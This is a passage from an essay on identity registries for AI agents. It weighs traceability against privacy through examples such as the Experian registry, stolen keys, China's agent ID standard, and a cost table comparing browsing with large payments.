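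Private registries raise the same problem. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* reports that the credit bureau Experian launched a registry in April 2026 that continuously scores agents' behaviour. Network companies can check an agent's token before its request reaches the shop's website, so the registry can in effect decide which agents get through. The article compares this to a credit score that its subject cannot inspect or appeal, and argues instead for signed credentials that work with any registry and a public log of revocations. Its author promotes a company that sells part of this alternative. A public log would let outsiders spot arbitrary revocations, but it would also expose the shop's problems unless it used pseudonyms that only the affected supplier could recognise.

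A rival could misuse the registry without breaking into it. If three complaints are enough to suspend an agent, a rival that owns three small companies could file one from each in the week before Christmas. The registry should accept complaints only with proof of a real transaction. Except in an emergency, it should also ask the operator to respond before it suspends an agent.

A stolen key can also lead to a false accusation. Suppose a thief copies the key that the agent uses with the Portuguese supplier and uses it to send the 300 orders. The signatures are valid, so the trace leads to the shop owner. Separate keys limit the damage, because the stolen one doesn't work at the wholesaler. Chan and colleagues want everyone who can see an ID to learn when somebody has compromised it, which would also help the owner prove later that the theft came before the orders. In the Chinese system, by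 contrast, the agencies do not notify a person when an authority identifies her, so she may not know she needs to defend herself.

A genuine registration can still name the wrong person. He et al. expect criminals to pay, coerce or trick people into registering agents for them, as happened with other real-name systems. Someone who passes the identity check once can then register any number of agents. An investigator who stops at the registered name would accuse the person who registered the agent rather than the criminal using it.

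### Could agent IDs serve mass control?

One published objection to Chan and colleagues' proposal is that an authority cannot certify an agent as safe without examining its model, memory and task. For a personal assistant, these might include the user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. Governments would probably control the authority, and most people live in countries where courts and civil organisations could not restrain it. The objector would therefore require IDs only for the agents of businesses and governments. For personal agents, a user ID and perhaps the model's version would be enough, and anything more would require a court order.

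The privacy objection is stronger against certification than against a bare identifier, which a registry can issue without reading an agent's memory. Chan and colleagues describe one scenario in which an auditor reads an agent's entire interaction history to check for hidden commands. They acknowledge the privacy problem and suggest testing the agent's behaviour instead.

China has begun to issue identifiers. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, report that agents in key industries received more than 2,000 unique, traceable codes in July. That is a small number of industrial agents, so it is poor evidence of control over the population. Registration in the system that He and colleagues describe is voluntary under present law, but they expect growing pressure to register as more services require it. They acknowledge that critics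 could say the system hides people from businesses while making the whole agent economy visible to the state. They answer that split custody is defensible only where courts effectively constrain the tracing authority, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

Exempting personal agents would protect the tenant in Porto, but personal agents are hard to define. The Tartu shop's agent has almost as much information about its owner's habits as a personal assistant would, and the person behind the scam calls could claim to be a private user. It may be easier to base the requirement on what the agent is about to do.

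### Who bears the costs

| Cost | Who bears it | What lowers it | What that makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles from combined records | The principal | A separate pseudonym and key for each counterparty | Suppliers cannot warn one another |
| Records of moves | The principal, and staff who travel with the agent's device | Fewer fields and early deletion | Late investigations |
| Theft from the registry | Everyone registered | Split custody | Auditing a trace from start to finish |
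| Wrongful revocation | The principal and her customers | Reasons, a hearing and an appeal | Stopping a harmful agent quickly |
| False accusation | The person whose key or name somebody misused | Separate keys, notice and other evidence | Keeping an investigation secret |
| Hidden identity of a wrongdoer | The victim | A payment from the operator's bond without naming the principal | Keeping registration cheap |

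Under an escrow, the Portuguese supplier cannot find out by itself whose agent cheated it (last row). He and colleagues defend this as necessary for privacy, since any method that let victims unmask a principal would also help companies that want to profile her. But hardly anyone would go to court over a €30 kettle. If the registry could pay small claims from a bond, the victim would get the money without needing the principal's name.

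### Browsing and large payments

Traceability's harms to privacy and security fall partly on innocent people, so any requirement for an identifier should depend on how much damage the identifier prevents. Suppose one visit in 10,000 to a listings site does €1 of damage, while one payment in 1,000 is a fraud of €20,000. The expected loss is €0.0001 per visit and €20 per payment. If an identifier prevents half of each, it saves €0.00005 per visit and €10 per payment. Even if the loss of privacy from each check were valued at only one cent, it would be 200 times the benefit for a visit and a thousandth of the benefit for a payment.

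Traceability doesn't reduce privacy equally in both cases, but the difference usually supports the same conclusion. Someone who reads about a disease or looks for a cheaper flat may reveal more than someone who buys kettles in bulk. A bank that makes a large payment must know its customer anyway, so it learns little from an identifier.

Hadfield and colleagues draw the same distinction for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash. Chan and colleagues would require IDs mainly for large financial transactions and for services that let agents contact people. Agents without an ID could still use services, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests. He and colleagues leave the level of detail to whoever designs the identity system, with options ranging from no record, to one record per session or call, to a signature on every message. In the Chinese system,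 each service decides only whether to require a verified call.

When the tenant's agent writes to a landlord, a pseudonym would let the landlord block the agent or report a scam. When the agent pays a €1,500 deposit, the bank could require proof that the tenant authorised that sum for that flat. The landlord would learn the tenant's name when she signs the lease, and sites where she only browsed listings would never need her name.
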